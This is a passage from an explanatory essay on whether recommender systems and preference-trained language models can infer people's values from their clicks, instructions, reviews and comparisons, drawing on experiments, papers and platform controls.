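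That difference matters because the score measures agreement with later choices. Suppose a participant writes that the agent should always take the higher average payment. Offered $30 for certain or an 80 per cent chance of $40, she takes the $30 because the risk makes her nervous, although the gamble pays $32 on average. An agent that follows her instruction picks the gamble and is marked wrong, while one that has seen her avoid similar gambles picks the $30 and is marked right. If she would stand by her rule after thinking it over, the agent that followed it served her better despite its lower score. The experiment therefore can't show whether her instruction or her past choices are closer to her considered preference.

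The results on inconsistent choosers can be read in the same two ways. Suppose someone takes the $30 in that example, but prefers a 20 per cent chance of $40 to a 25 per cent chance of $30. According to expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, dividing both chances by four shouldn't change her preference. Ellis and Huang counted up to four such departures from the theory per person. Each departure was associated with a 4.1-point fall in accuracy for the agent with the instructions, but only a 2.6-point fall for the agent with the choices. Ellis and Huang suggest that people with more departures have more complicated preferences, which are harder to describe. But these people may instead make more mistakes, which the agent with the choices may have learned to predict.

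The experiment was also a favourable setting for learning preferences from choices. Everyone saw both options on the screen with summary statistics, nothing started automatically, and money depended on the result. A feed in the evening is a less favourable setting, because something like present bias can make people's choices differ from what they say they want. Ellis and Huang note that in such cases a person's true preferences may be unclear.

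People couldn't reliably tell which source represented them better. The agent based on their choices was more accurate for 46 per cent of participants, the agent based on their instructions was more accurate for 28 per cent, and the rest were tied. When asked which agent should act for them, 56 per cent of those without a tie picked the more accurate one, which is not reliably better than chance. Letting users decide whether a platform judges them by their words or their clicks would respect their wishes, but on this evidence it wouldn't improve predictions much.

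### What a review adds to a click

Text did considerably better in another comparison. In *A Description is Worth a Million Clicks*, Cruz and colleagues (2026) gave a language model item descriptions and people's reviews, and the model matched collaborative filtering trained on about a million interactions.

*Large Language Models are Competitive Near Cold-start Recommenders* (2023) collected people's tastes both as written descriptions and as lists of items. It also collected their ratings of recommended and random items. When the system had little data about a person, a language model given only the written description was competitive with item-based collaborative filtering.

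A chapter on such systems, *Large Language Model Driven Recommendation* (2024), points out that clicks, purchases and ratings are easy to train on in huge numbers because they come in fixed formats, but that they give only a narrow view of the person. When the woman abandons a joinery lesson, the log records that she stopped watching, but not whether she was bored by joinery, the teacher's voice or the five minutes of sponsorship at the start. Collaborative filtering has to infer the reason from other people's records, which works only to the extent that people who abandon lessons for different reasons also behave differently elsewhere.

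If a viewer writes "I'd love this if he picked up the chisel in the first minute", a model doesn't have to infer what put her off. She has named the feature and said how she would change it. She has also said how she would respond to a different version of the clip, which no record of the clips she was offered can contain. Because her reason is in words, a model can compare it with the description of a lesson that nobody has watched yet.

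Reviews can also correct some of the errors that come from relying on clicks. A customer may write that she bought a novel as a present for her father, or that a video didn't have the ending its caption described. The log shows only an ordinary purchase and a completed view.

The language model also relies on other people's records, because it had already learned from an enormous amount of text, much of it by people explaining what they liked and why. The description therefore didn't replace a million clicks by itself. Reviewers are also unusual, since most people never write reviews. Those who do may write about things they loved or hated, or give the reason that sounds best. If the woman is ashamed of watching quarrels, she is unlikely to review them.

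Reviews may have worked better than written instructions for lotteries because a review is about a particular thing the person has just experienced. Most people can say why they gave up on a book, and the description of the next item uses much the same vocabulary as the review. The lottery instructions had to cover in advance every trade-off between chance and amount that might come up, and few people know their own attitude to risk well enough to state it as a general rule.

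### Telling Facebook what you want

Platforms have started to take such requests directly. In October 2026 Meta announced controls for Facebook that accept instructions in users' own words. *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes how the system builds a list of a person's interests from her actions in the app. She can remove topics from the list or add new ones, and tell a chatbot what she would like to see more of. The controls cover the main feed and Reels, Facebook's short videos (Hutchinson, 2026, *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*). If she marks a post as interesting or not interesting, the app may also ask what she liked or disliked about it, and her answer makes the feedback more like a review than a click.

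A person's request can have little effect if it changes only the order of items the app has already retrieved. If those items are all quarrels, reordering them can't produce a lesson on dovetail joints. *CTRL-Rec* (2025) proposes a way for requests in ordinary language to influence both retrieval and ranking. It also lets engineers balance the request against the person's engagement.

Somebody has to set that balance between instructions and behaviour, because the two often conflict. As early as 2022, Meta described cases where people liked a post and then asked to see fewer posts like it. The woman might type "fewer quarrels, more woodworking" and then, over the next week, finish most of the quarrels that still appear.

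Language models handle such conflicts differently. Ellis and Huang gave an agent both a person's choices and her instructions. When the two pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the instructions 67 per cent of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did so 49 per cent of the time. Ellis and Huang think this reflects differences in how the two companies train their models. If so, how much weight a person's instructions get may depend on which company's model her app uses.

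Trattner (2026) reports in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?* that Facebook combines users' instructions with the signals it already had. According to Hutchinson, it gives a newly added interest extra weight only for a limited period. This is sensible because people's interests change, and someone who asked for wedding videos in May may be sick of them by August. But if the extra weight fades while the user keeps watching quarrels to the end, the feed could drift back to where it was.

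Trattner, who studies news recommenders, argues that a user's correction shouldn't be treated as just another signal. His example is a person who reads everything about an illness for two weeks while a friend waits for test results. The results are reassuring, but the feed keeps showing her articles about the illness. Trattner proposes that an explicit pause or removal should last for its stated duration unless she deliberately changes it, even if she reads a related article in the meantime. A milder request to see less of something could stay open to revision.

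Statistics give a good reason to side with Trattner here. The woman asked for fewer quarrels because she finds them hard to stop watching, so we would expect her to finish them whether or not she has changed her mind. Suppose she would finish 90 per cent of quarrels if she now wanted them back, and 85 per cent if she still wanted fewer. Ten finished quarrels in a row then multiply the odds that she has changed her mind by only $(0.90/0.85)^{10}$, or about 1.8, so a system that drops her request after ten finished clips is treating weak evidence as strong. If she searched for quarrels by name, the evidence would be far stronger. Someone who wanted them back might do that on 10 per cent of evenings, and someone who wanted fewer on 0.5 per cent, so a single search would multiply the odds by 20.

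The other half of her request is harder. If the app supplies woodworking lessons and she abandons every one for a month, her behaviour carries some information. She may have requested lessons that would suit the person she would like to be, or the app may have picked dull ones. It seems better to ask her than to obey her request or overrule it, and the follow-up questions Facebook has introduced could be a good way to do so. She might reply that she wants shorter lessons, or that she would rather not watch anything after ten.

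A request can also be vague about what it covers. Trattner separates the source, subject and style of coverage, because a reader may want to keep following her local newspaper but see fewer disaster videos. Reducing a topic, pausing it for a month and excluding it until further notice are also different requests. TikTok says its topic controls don't eliminate a subject entirely. A user can check whether the app interpreted her written request correctly only if it shows her its interpretation.

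A user may also feel in control of a recommender when she isn't. Stray, Halevy and colleagues warn of this in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* and mention placebo controls. Trattner suggests testing over time whether controls do what they promise, for example by checking whether an excluded topic comes back early and whether "show less" reduces a topic's frequency against a suitable baseline. European law doesn't yet generally require such tests. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommenders and how users can influence them, and the largest platforms must offer at least one option that doesn't rely on profiling.

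How much this helps depends on how many people use it. Cunningham and colleagues found that few people use ranking controls, although what those few ask for agrees well with surveys and measures of quality. Stray and colleagues list "recommender controls that people use" among the field's open problems. Typing a sentence is easier than searching through menus, so more people may do it, but somebody who never writes to the app will still get a feed based mostly on what she watched.

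## Would an accurate model of preferences be a model of values?

If all the repairs worked, the app would correctly infer which clips the woman noticed, what she believed about them and which of her habits she would disown. It could predict what she would choose on her calmest day from any menu like those she has seen. Its model of her considered preferences would be accurate, but the model could still differ from her values in three ways.

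A person may prefer something she judges to be bad. A man can hope, calmly and with full information, that his brother's business fails, and still think the hope is ugly. A person may also have values about matters she never faces as a personal choice, such as whether courts are fair or whether elephants survive the century. And a pattern that predicts her choices among familiar options may fail on new ones. If every woodworking teacher she has liked was both patient and over sixty, a preference for patience and a preference for older teachers predict the same choices until she is offered a patient teacher of twenty-five.

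### Gabriel's three objections

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, compares several things an AI system might align with, from a person's instructions to her values. A system can observe revealed preferences and act on them when it has no time to ask. But they cover only the choices people actually face, so they are a poor guide to emergencies. Gabriel then raises three objections that would apply even if the system inferred the preferences correctly.

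People sometimes prefer things that harm them. They may be unaware of the harm, be addicted, discount the future steeply, or want to hurt themselves. Better information and more self-control would help in most of these cases but not in the last. Gabriel cites David Hume's view that full information and sound reasoning about means are compatible with any goal, including a cruel or self-destructive one.

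People also have preferences about how others live. Suppose a man gets a benefit of 10 from reading a novel in his own home, and twenty neighbours each lose 1 because they disapprove. A system that adds up preferences calculates a total of −10 and hides the book from him. *Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences* (2026) studies a principle that would prevent this. Under this principle, if two options differ only in what happens to one person, society must ignore everyone else's preferences between them. This protects the reader, but it also rules out counting a mother's wish for her son to recover from an illness. The paper notes that people who want such wishes to count can treat its result as an argument against such a strong principle.

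Gabriel's last objection is that preferences adapt to circumstances. He quotes Amartya Sen's observation that people who have had little opportunity and little hope may become reconciled to deprivation more easily than others. A girl from a town where no woman has ever become an engineer may never search for an engineering course. Her preference for other courses may be stable, calm and based on accurate knowledge of her chances, and the app may not have caused it. If the app recommended courses to match that preference, it would still help to keep women from her town out of engineering.

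Gabriel concludes that "AI cannot be made ethical just by learning from people's existing choices", because facts about what people do or believe don't settle what anyone ought to do. He would have AI systems follow moral principles instead. Since people reasonably disagree about morality, he thinks the main task is to find a fair way of choosing those principles rather than discover the true moral theory.

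### What preferences are built from

A preference is a ranking of one thing above another, without the reason for it. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that this makes preferences the wrong starting point, because people construct them from values and reasons. They use "values" to mean concepts such as honesty, beauty and health, which both describe and evaluate a thing.

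They suggest modelling a decision in three stages. A person evaluates her options by several separate standards, weighs those standards against each other for her situation, and then acts. A woman choosing between a joinery lesson and a phone call to her sister might consider how much she would learn and how kind it would be to call. On most evenings she chooses the lesson, but on the evening after her sister's operation, kindness counts for more and she calls. As with the woman who drinks tea before important meetings, an observer who knows only her usual ranking will predict the wrong choice that evening. Knowing her standards would give the observer a chance of predicting the call.

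A defender of preferences could count a call on that evening as a separate option, just as taking the last apple can count as different from taking one of two. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that a list of such comparisons would be enormous and would give little or no guidance in situations it didn't already cover.

Sometimes people weigh two options and still can't rank them. One example is someone who can stay in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty, or move to one that offers material security but no political freedom. If the two options were exactly equal for her, a slightly higher salary abroad should decide it, yet for many people it wouldn't. A utility function can't represent this, because it gives each option a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is larger. A system that relies on a utility function may steer her towards a country before she has formed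 a preference.

The same objection is weak for buying groceries, planning a trip or doing maths homework, where people readily trade quality against cost or time against comfort. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a single score can work in such narrow settings, especially for a system with a limited task. They propose that a general assistant should aim to meet the standards of a good assistant, which society would have to agree on. Such an assistant would learn what a person prefers, but also admit when a choice is hard, respect values that conflict with her immediate request, and refuse to harm others directly.

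### What "Full-Stack Alignment" proposes

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) extend the argument to institutions in *Full-Stack Alignment*. A user wants meaningful connection. The recommender measures this as engagement, the company reports it as daily active users, and investors see it as quarterly revenue. If only the recommender were fixed, the company would still have reason to undo the fix. They therefore want to align AI systems and the institutions around them at the same time, using a description of values that stays intact at each step.

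On one view, a preference ordering isn't a model of values, because it mixes values with impulses, social pressure and addiction. Writing values down as plain text isn't enough either. If a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, an instruction to "be helpful" could mean giving the answers, refusing so that the student learns, or explaining the concepts without the answers.

One proposal is to use "thick models of value", which restrict what can count as a value without listing the correct ones, much as grammar restricts what can count as a sentence. Under these models, a value must be part of living well, not merely a means to something else, and it must be connected to real situations or practices. A model might also test whether a consideration remains beneficial from many people's standpoints, as honesty tends to. It might accept a new value only if it improves on an old one,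 for instance by correcting an omission. Someone torn between honesty and tact might come to see both as forms of respect, which would help her decide when each should come first.

The most developed example is moral graph elicitation, by Oliver Klingefjord and colleagues. A language model interviews people about difficult cases, such as how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. It asks what they would pay attention to in choosing a response, rather than whether they are for or against abortion, and they might mention whether the response is kind or supportive. A similar interview could ask the woman what she notices about an evening she is glad to have had. If she mentioned learning to do something with her hands, the app could look for clips that offer this, including kinds she has never watched.

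Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that thick models are still mostly theoretical, with few implementations. The restrictions on what counts as a value also exclude some disputed cases. One version leaves out "acquiring wealth" because it is only a means, but a man who grew up poor might disagree. Edelman and colleagues also warn that a user in a long dialogue may simply accept a model's suggestions, and it isn't clear that a structured interview avoids this.

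### The case for deferring to choices

All these alternatives require someone to judge which of a person's preferences deserve attention, and there are good reasons to be wary of that. A choice about her own life may have authority because it is hers, even if it is unwise. A company that claims to know better usually has money at stake, and there is no agreed measure of value for checking such claims. *Positive Alignment* (2026), which favours AI that supports human flourishing, leaves open when a system may resist what a person says she wants. It also leaves open who has the standing to define flourishing, whether individuals, communities, AI companies or democratic institutions.

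Evidence that people make mistakes isn't enough to justify overruling them. *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* (2024) shows this with medical decisions. If a treatment is worth giving whenever the chance of illness is above 30 per cent, a doctor who puts the chance at 70 per cent when it is really 40 has made a large error but still makes the right decision. A single rule for everyone can also give some people the wrong option. Suppose that, out of 100 people, 60 would be better off with lessons and 40 with quarrels, all by the same amount. If 30 of them choose wrongly when left alone, 70 get the better option, while showing everyone lessons gives it to only 60. The rule does better once more than 40 choose wrongly. An app could do better than either by tailoring its choices, but only if it could tell the two groups apart.

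Stuart Russell's proposal for safe AI tries to build in this kind of deference. His *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* sets out three principles: a machine's only objective should be to realise human preferences, it should start out uncertain what they are, and human behaviour should be its ultimate source of information about them. Critics ask whose values he would install, and Noema's *Human-Compatible AI* reports his reply that he isn't proposing to install any single set.

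*Position* (2026), a workshop paper, argues that even coherent and legitimate preferences often lead societies into dysfunction, so AI should align with people's aspirations instead of their aggregated preferences. But somebody has to say what those aspirations are, and a defender of choice can ask who would do that.

Several claims are called deference, and only some of them hold up. The claim that choices are values fails because it can't account for the man who is ashamed of what he hopes for or the girl who expects too little. The claim that people are entitled to run their own lives survives all of Gabriel's objections, as long as it covers only their own lives. It supports giving the woman a working control and obeying it, but not inferring what she wants from how long she watched. The more modest claim that choices are the best evidence available when the stakes are low and the options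 are familiar also survives, and it covers much ordinary shopping.

Distrust of people who claim to know better is a good reason not to override the woman's explicit decisions, but a weaker reason to rank her feed by clicks. The app has to put something first, and when her clicks conflict with the limits she sets for herself, ranking by clicks also means choosing one over the other.

### Training language models on comparisons

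Companies that train chatbots on people's comparisons of answers use the same logit rule as Bayesian Personalised Ranking. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the choice model behind direct preference optimisation, a common training method.

The data record only which answer each person chose as better, and standard training pools everyone's choices to fit a single set of scores. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) objects that current methods treat preferences, and the unexamined values behind them, as uniform and unchanging.

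However, people don't always mark the answer they prefer. They are often asked something like which answer follows the instructions better, and someone who enjoys the ruder answer can still mark the more accurate one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call these judgements of "goodness-of-a-kind". They argue that companies describe this training as alignment with preferences when it teaches a model the standards for a particular job. Those standards are arguably a better target than preferences, but a standard for following instructions may not apply in other situations.

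Values are also hard to find in comparisons that people make freely. Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, looked at conversations from PRISM, an older dataset in which people chose between chatbot answers and commented on them. They kept the conversations about values or controversial subjects and used a language model to sort the reasons in the comments. Agreement with the person's values was a reason in only 11.4 per cent of the comments, compared with 55.7 per cent for helpfulness, 29.5 per cent for factual accuracy and 17.4 per cent for fluency. A comment could give several reasons.

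Yao and colleagues split the pairs of answers into four equal groups by how much the values they expressed differed. The share of comments that mentioned values did not rise steadily with that difference. It was 5.7 per cent in the group with the smallest difference, then 15.5, 13.9 and 10.4 per cent in the others. These figures may understate the role of values, since someone who calls an answer helpful may mean that it helped her do what she thinks is right. But a model trained only on which answer won cannot distinguish an answer chosen for that reason from one chosen for its tidy layout.

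The project's main part is a new dataset, Re³Culture, in which more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore ranked the values behind their answers to specific questions. Two participants thought media companies should be held responsible for spreading misinformation. The one from Singapore cared mainly about accuracy, and the one from China about public safety and social order. They might well disagree about an accurate report that could start a panic, but nobody could predict that from their shared answer.

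A person's answers to a standard questionnaire about values in general predicted which of two values they would rank higher in a specific situation only about 53 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Participants' rankings also changed with the subject. On average, they put conformity ahead of self-direction on questions of law and rights, but self-direction well ahead on questions about their own lives.

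### The value or the surface feature?

*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models learn the value behind a set of choices or a surface feature that happens to go with it. In its example, the user of a health assistant keeps choosing doctors who take time to explain things, and by coincidence all those doctors work in family medicine. The assistant could learn to look for doctors who explain things or for family doctors.

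In the test, a model read 5, 20 or 40 choices by one user. For example, the user might always choose an AI tool that avoids harm and writes formally over one that is fair and writes informally. The model then had to predict which tool the user would choose when the writing styles were swapped, so that the tool that avoids harm wrote informally and the fair one wrote formally. The researchers counted how often the model picked the option with the preferred value. They ran about 105,000 usable trials on nine models from Google, OpenAI and Meta.

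The models followed the value in 30 per cent of trials, and each model did so less than half the time. Larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones from the same family. The number of examples made almost no difference, which makes sense because the value and the surface feature predicted every example equally well.

That also means the examples contain no evidence for either explanation, so the score measures which one a model assumes. Ashkinaze and colleagues agree that it isn't always reasonable to predict the choice that fits the value. But when they explicitly told the models to generalise from the value, the rate rose only to 33 per cent. When they asked for step-by-step reasoning without that instruction, it fell to 25 per cent, apparently because the models focused on surface features. The models did well when the researchers told them which values the options stood for, so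 they seem to have had trouble inferring the value behind the choices.

When people were told which value a user preferred, they predicted the matching choice 91 per cent of the time. They didn't have to infer the value from examples, so their score isn't directly comparable with the models'. The newest models in the study date from April 2025 and are far weaker than those of late 2026, so the 30 per cent figure may no longer hold. But the examples would be ambiguous to any model. Telling the two explanations apart requires a choice on which they differ, such as whether she watches a patient woodworking teacher who is twenty-five. A recommender that keeps offering clips like the ones she has finished may never give her that choice.

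### Does pooling across people help?

If one person's choices are ambiguous, it is tempting to look for agreement among many. That works best when their errors are independent. Let $n$ people each give an estimate of how worthwhile quarrels are, with errors of the same typical size, and let ρ be the correlation between any two people's errors. Their average is then as accurate as the average of

$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

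people whose errors are independent. With a correlation of 0.2, a hundred people are worth about 4.8 independent ones, and a million are worth 5.

Collaborative filtering makes the correlation worse by design, because it looks for people who resemble each other. Similar users share tastes, but they also tend to have seen the same clips and find the same things hard to resist. The app chose the woman's nearest neighbours because they finish the clips she finishes, so the fact that they also finish quarrels doesn't confirm that she values them. If half of all the people with logs like hers value the quarrels and half just find them hard to resist, her hundred nearest neighbours will probably be split about evenly too.

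Agreement among people with different feeds, habits and weaknesses is better evidence, for the same reason that platforms treat approval from people who usually disagree as a sign of quality. But even this kind of agreement can be wrong. Edelman and colleagues point out that a model of preferences represents the rejection of slavery as a change of taste rather than as moral progress.

When people disagree, pooling their preferences requires a rule for settling the disagreement. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that standard preference training amounts to the Borda count, a voting rule that gives an answer a point each time a person ranks it above another answer. Suppose 60 people rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and 40 rank them B, C, A. A gets 120 points, B gets 140 and C gets 40, so B wins although 60 per cent of people prefer A to B. If C were left out, A would win. The result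 therefore depends partly on which other answers the company included.

Pooling preferences can also let a majority outvote the people who know most. If most raters don't notice a certain kind of insult, a model trained on their ratings won't learn to avoid it, however much the insult hurts its targets. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the people a harm affects most directly. As Stray and colleagues observe, voting theory can help analyse such trade-offs, but designers still have to decide whose preferences count in which situations.

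### Could recommenders discover human values?

*could we use recommender systems to figure out human values*, a short post on the forum LessWrong, asks whether this would make sense and how to do it. One commenter answers no, "unless we do something special", because recommenders are very good at finding what people want in the short term, which often conflicts with what they want in the longer term. The commenter mentions being addicted to YouTube's short videos, and asks what the post means by "human values". Another commenter objects that most recommenders optimise for engagement and don't try to model values at all.

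Both replies seem right about recommenders as companies usually run them, but changing the objective wouldn't be enough. Even a recommender that predicted considered preferences perfectly would learn only about things it could offer as items, and its own suggestions would have influenced some of the preferences it found. The answer also depends on what "values" means. Better surveys and longer experiments could reveal some of people's values if the word means long-term wants, but if it means the standards by which people judge their wants, the evidence has to include their reasons.

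A related forum essay, *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, suggests what the "something special" might be. It recommends methods that learn from higher-quality human feedback, and interfaces that let people convey more of their preferences. A recommender could help decide whom to ask and what to ask them. It could find the woman and the nurse, whose logs are identical, and ask each whether she would want the same evening again, and why. It could also offer someone a clip that separates two explanations of her past choices, and then ask her about what she picked.
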